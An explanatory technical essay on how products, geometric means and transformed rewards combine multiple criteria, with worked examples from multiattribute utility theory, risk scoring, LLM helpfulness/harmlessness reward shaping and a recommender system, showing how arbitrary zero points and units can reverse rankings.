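A few questions determine the constants. The designer considers an answer with the best accuracy and the worst clarity, and compares it with a gamble that gives the best level of both with probability p and otherwise the worst level of both. The value of p that makes the two equally good is k₁. A similar question about clarity gives k₂. Since u must be 1 when both criteria are at their best, k is (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂). With more criteria, k is the number other than zero that satisfies 1 + k = (1 + kk₁)(1 + kk₂)(1 + kk₃)…

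If the answers are 0.3 and 0.2, then k is 8.33. The accuracy factor runs from 1 to 3.5 and the clarity factor from 1 to 2.67. Neither reaches zero, so accuracy still affects the value of an answer with the worst clarity.

The sign of k depends on whether a person treats the criteria as complements or substitutes. A choice between two gambles shows which. The first gamble gives an even chance of an answer that is best on both accuracy and clarity or one that is worst on both. The second gives an even chance of an answer that is best on accuracy and worst on clarity or one that is the reverse. Someone who prefers the first gamble treats the criteria as complements, and k is positive. Someone who prefers the second treats them as substitutes, like two alarms when one is enough, and k is negative. If the person is indifferent, k is zero and the utility is a plain weighted sum.

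A plain product u₁u₂ is the extreme case in which k₁ and k₂ are both zero. It is wrong if a designer considers perfect accuracy with the worst clarity any better than the worst of both.

The worst and best levels are only reference points. If the designer chooses a different worst level and answers the questions again, the constants change but the ranking doesn't. Keeping the old constants with the new level would be a mistake. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, found this kind of problem at the consulting firm Woodward-Clyde, whose planners had weighted twelve objectives without explicitly considering their ranges. Retained earnings had a weight of 0.12 over a range of 0 to 8 per cent of fees. If the range had run to 16 per cent and value rose in a straight line, the same weight would have made each percentage point worth half as much.

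The ranges also keep the factors positive. In the example where k is 8.33, the accuracy factor is 1 + 2.5u₁, which reaches zero when u₁ is −0.4. Below that level, making an answer clearer would lower its utility. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* proves more generally that if utility has no upper or lower limit, a form of this kind must either be additive or reverse some preferences.

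### Probability times severity

Safety teams often rank risks by multiplying the probability of a failure by its severity. Suppose failure A has a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 3, and failure B has a probability of 0.02 and a severity of 20. The products are 0.3 and 0.4, so B ranks higher. If the severity scale instead started 5 points higher, adding 5 to every severity, the severities would be 8 and 25 and the products 0.8 and 0.5, so A would rank higher.

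The expected severity of a risk is ps + (1 − p)s₀, where s₀ is the severity when nothing goes wrong. Multiplying p by s leaves out the second term, so it is correct only if s₀ is zero. If harmless outcomes score 5, the team should multiply p by s − 5, which gives 0.3 and 0.4 again. With that subtraction, severity can be on an interval scale.

If the team grades both probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the grades, the result is not an expected loss, because an event graded 4 for probability may be a hundred times as likely as one graded 2, not twice as likely.

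Multiplying the severity of a harm by its probability doesn't put it in the same unit as helpfulness either. The ranking of risks by expected harm is the same whatever unit severity is measured in, but a reward that subtracts expected harm from helpfulness depends on that unit. The designer therefore still has to decide how much helpfulness makes up for a given harm.

### Log-sigmoid rewards

Chatbot developers often train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and add their scores. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) replaced this sum with one equivalent to a product. They counted a response as good on a property if people would prefer it to a reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this preference is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the response's reward and r_ref is the reference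 response's reward. Subtracting r_ref also removes the arbitrary constant that a learned reward includes for each prompt.

They used the logarithm of this probability as the new reward for each property and added the results. The sum is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. If the judgments of the different properties are independent for any given prompt and response, this product is the probability that the response is good on every property.

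In their worked example, one response has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The ordinary rewards, measured from the references, are 2.20 and 2.20 for the first response and −0.20 and 4.60 for the second. Added before rounding, both pairs total 4.39. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, so the more balanced response scores clearly higher.

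They chose the logarithm because of the drift penalty, under which the best policy reweights the reference model's responses by exp(reward/β). If the reward is log p and β is 1, that weight is p. The trained model then produces responses in the same proportions as the reference model would if someone kept only the good ones. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the response about 1 per cent more likely, whereas with ordinary rewards it would become ten times as likely.

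The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of zero does in any product. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their rewards. Suppose a designer lowered the reference reward for the first property in the worked example by 3 units. The balanced response would then have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, and the other would have 0.94 and 0.99. The products would be about 0.90 and 0.93, which reverses the order of the two responses.

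Multiplying the probabilities also makes the substantial assumption that they are independent. If half the judges find a response helpful and half find it harmless, the product is 0.25. But the share who find it both could be as high as 0.5, if the same judges approve on both counts, or as low as 0, if everyone who finds it helpful also finds it harmful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate reward models can't show how the judgments are related.

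In their experiments, the transformed rewards gave better results than the plain sum at every level of drift, as judged by a separate model. Chatbots trained on the plain sum usually did worse on either helpfulness or harmlessness. But the transformation also helped when there was only one reward, so part of the improvement may come from rewarding further gains in good responses less, rather than from how the properties combine.

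### The Inada-inspired transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took a similar idea from economics. The Inada conditions describe a utility function that is very steep when someone has almost nothing of a good and almost flat when they have plenty. Their transformation has a threshold τ for each reward. With the settings they chose, a reward r becomes

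- log(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ;
- 2(r − τ) if r is at or below τ.

The table compares this with the log-sigmoid.

| Distance from threshold or reference | −5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | −5.01 | −1.31 | −0.69 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Inada-inspired | −10 | −2 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.79 |

Neither transformation lets one very bad score cancel everything else, because both are nearly linear far below the threshold. They differ more at high scores, where a response can gain at most 0.69 by exceeding the log-sigmoid's reference, while the Inada-inspired reward keeps rising, though more and more slowly.

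Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness reward and, after a small search, set τ to 0, which is an arbitrary point on a learned reward's scale. Suppose response X has a helpfulness of 0 and a harmlessness of 1, and response Y has a helpfulness of 1 and a harmlessness of −1. After the transformation, X's total is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 and Y's is 1 − 2 = −1, so X scores higher. Adding 3 to the harmlessness of both responses before the transformation doesn't change any choice the reward model predicts, but X's total becomes 1.61 and Y's becomes 2.10, so Y scores higher.

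The 1 inside the logarithm has a unit, like the 1 in the objective for time saved. Choosing a new value for it whenever the reward's unit changes would fix the problem this causes. Measuring the threshold from a reference response, as Wang and colleagues did, would fix the problem with the zero.

In tests, a language model acting as judge preferred the transformed version's answers on harmlessness in 75 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 61 per cent, so more than half of the comparisons must have been ties. Helpfulness hardly changed. Removing the logarithm changed the results only slightly, but reducing the slope below the threshold from 2 to 1 severely reduced helpfulness. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the steeper penalty for harmful answers rather than from the part that resembles a product.

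Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, choose the arbitrary shift by convention. They combine rewards using a family of formulas that includes the sum and the minimum, with the weighted geometric mean as a limiting case. Because these formulas need non-negative rewards, Xiong and Singh set each reward's average under a base policy to a constant C.

The value of C can change the ranking. Suppose one response is 1 below average on the first reward and 4 above on the second, and another is 1 above average on both. With C at 2, the rewards are (1, 6) and (3, 3), and the products are 6 and 9. With C at 10, they are (9, 14) and (11, 11), and the products are 126 and 121. As C grows, the product ranks responses more like a sum does, because the differences between scores become small relative to the scores themselves.

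### Rescaling between the worst and best sample

ByteDance's *OneTrans-GSR* (November 2026) describes a shopping recommender trained with a geometric mean. Its reward models score a whole list of recommendations on clicks, orders, sales value and repurchases. For each request, the program samples 32 lists and rescales the scores on each objective so that the worst list gets 0 and the best gets 1. It raises any score below 0.0001 to 0.0001, then takes a weighted geometric mean of each list's four scores.

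Like range normalisation across people, this removes each objective's unit and zero but makes the ranking of two lists depend on the other lists in the group. Two lists might score (8, 3) and (5, 5) on two equally weighted objectives.

| Third list in the group | (8, 3) becomes | (5, 5) becomes | Geometric means | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (1, 0.33) | (0.5, 1) | 0.58 and 0.71 | (5, 5) |
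| (4, −4) | (1, 0.78) | (0.25, 1) | 0.88 and 0.50 | (8, 3) |

The third list never wins, but it determines which of the others does. The same thing can happen when all the scores are positive. ByteDance's system takes exponentials to produce positive scores for clicks, orders and sales value, and a third list with (4, 1) would also make (8, 3) the winner.

Rescaling can also make a trivial difference decisive. Suppose the four objectives have equal weights, and one list is the best in its group on three of them and the worst on clicks. Its score is the fourth root of 0.0001, which is 0.1. A list only a fifth of the way from worst to best on every objective scores 0.2 and ranks higher, even if the highest and lowest click scores differ by a tenth of one per cent. If all the click scores were equal, clicks would have no effect.

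A weighted geometric mean of the original positive scores would already have ranked any two lists the same way, whatever unit each score used and whatever other lists were in the group. Rescaling discards the original zero points that made this possible. A designer might still rescale to stop an objective with widely varying scores from dominating, but could also reduce that objective's exponent.

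Measured by the system's own reward models, the geometric mean improved orders and sales value over the previous system more than three alternative methods did. The gain in orders was 0.313, against 0.249 to 0.261 for the alternatives, and the gain in sales value was 0.287, against 0.105 to 0.206. One alternative, GDPO, did better on clicks (0.149 against 0.077). In a week-long test with real users, the new system raised sales value per user by 2.63 per cent. That test compared two complete systems, so it doesn't show how much the geometric mean contributed.

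### Expected products and expected logarithms

When outcomes are certain, it doesn't matter whether a system maximises a product or the sum of the logarithms, because the logarithm of the product equals that sum. The choice can matter when outcomes depend on chance, and Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*.

A system chooses between two actions. Action b earns a single reward of 4 and ends the run. Action a earns a reward of 2, after which the run ends with probability 3/5 and otherwise earns another 2, and so on. The rewards in a run multiply. The expected product for a is

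2 × 3/5 + 4 × (3/5)(2/5) + 8 × (3/5)(2/5)² + … = 6,

which is more than the 4 for b. With logarithms in base 2, each reward of 2 counts as 1, and action a earns 5/3 of them on average. Its expected sum of logarithms is therefore 5/3, which is less than the 2 for b.

Action a gives a product of 2 in 60 per cent of runs and 4, the same as b, in another 24 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent have products of 8 or more and contribute 3.84 of a's expected product of 6. Taking logarithms before averaging shrinks these large products much more than the small ones, so the expected logarithm is higher for b, whose results are steadier.

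In another of Baier and colleagues' examples, a plant population grows by 30 per cent in a good year and shrinks by 25 per cent in a bad one, and both are equally likely. The expected size grows by 2.5 per cent a year, so after 100 years it is almost 12 times the original. But a good year and a bad year together multiply the population by 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975. After 50 of each, the population is down to 28 per cent of its original size, and in the long run it dies out.

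The unit matters here too, because runs can have different numbers of factors. If a programmer halves every reward, action a always has a product of 1 and action b has a product of 2, so b now has the higher expected product. If the programmer doubles every reward instead, the expected sum of logarithms becomes 10/3 for a and 3 for b, so a now has the higher expected sum. A product over a varying number of steps therefore requires a reward of 1 to mean that a step changes nothing, as it does for growth rates.

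Even taking a root can change a choice under risk. Suppose one list of recommendations has an even chance of a product of 16 or 1, and another has a product of 7 for certain. The expected products are 8.5 and 7, so the uncertain list ranks higher. With two equally weighted objectives, the geometric mean is the square root of the product. Its expected values are 2.5 and 2.65, so the certain list ranks higher. To decide which ranking is right, the designer has to ask the people affected which gambles they would accept, because changing the units can't settle it.
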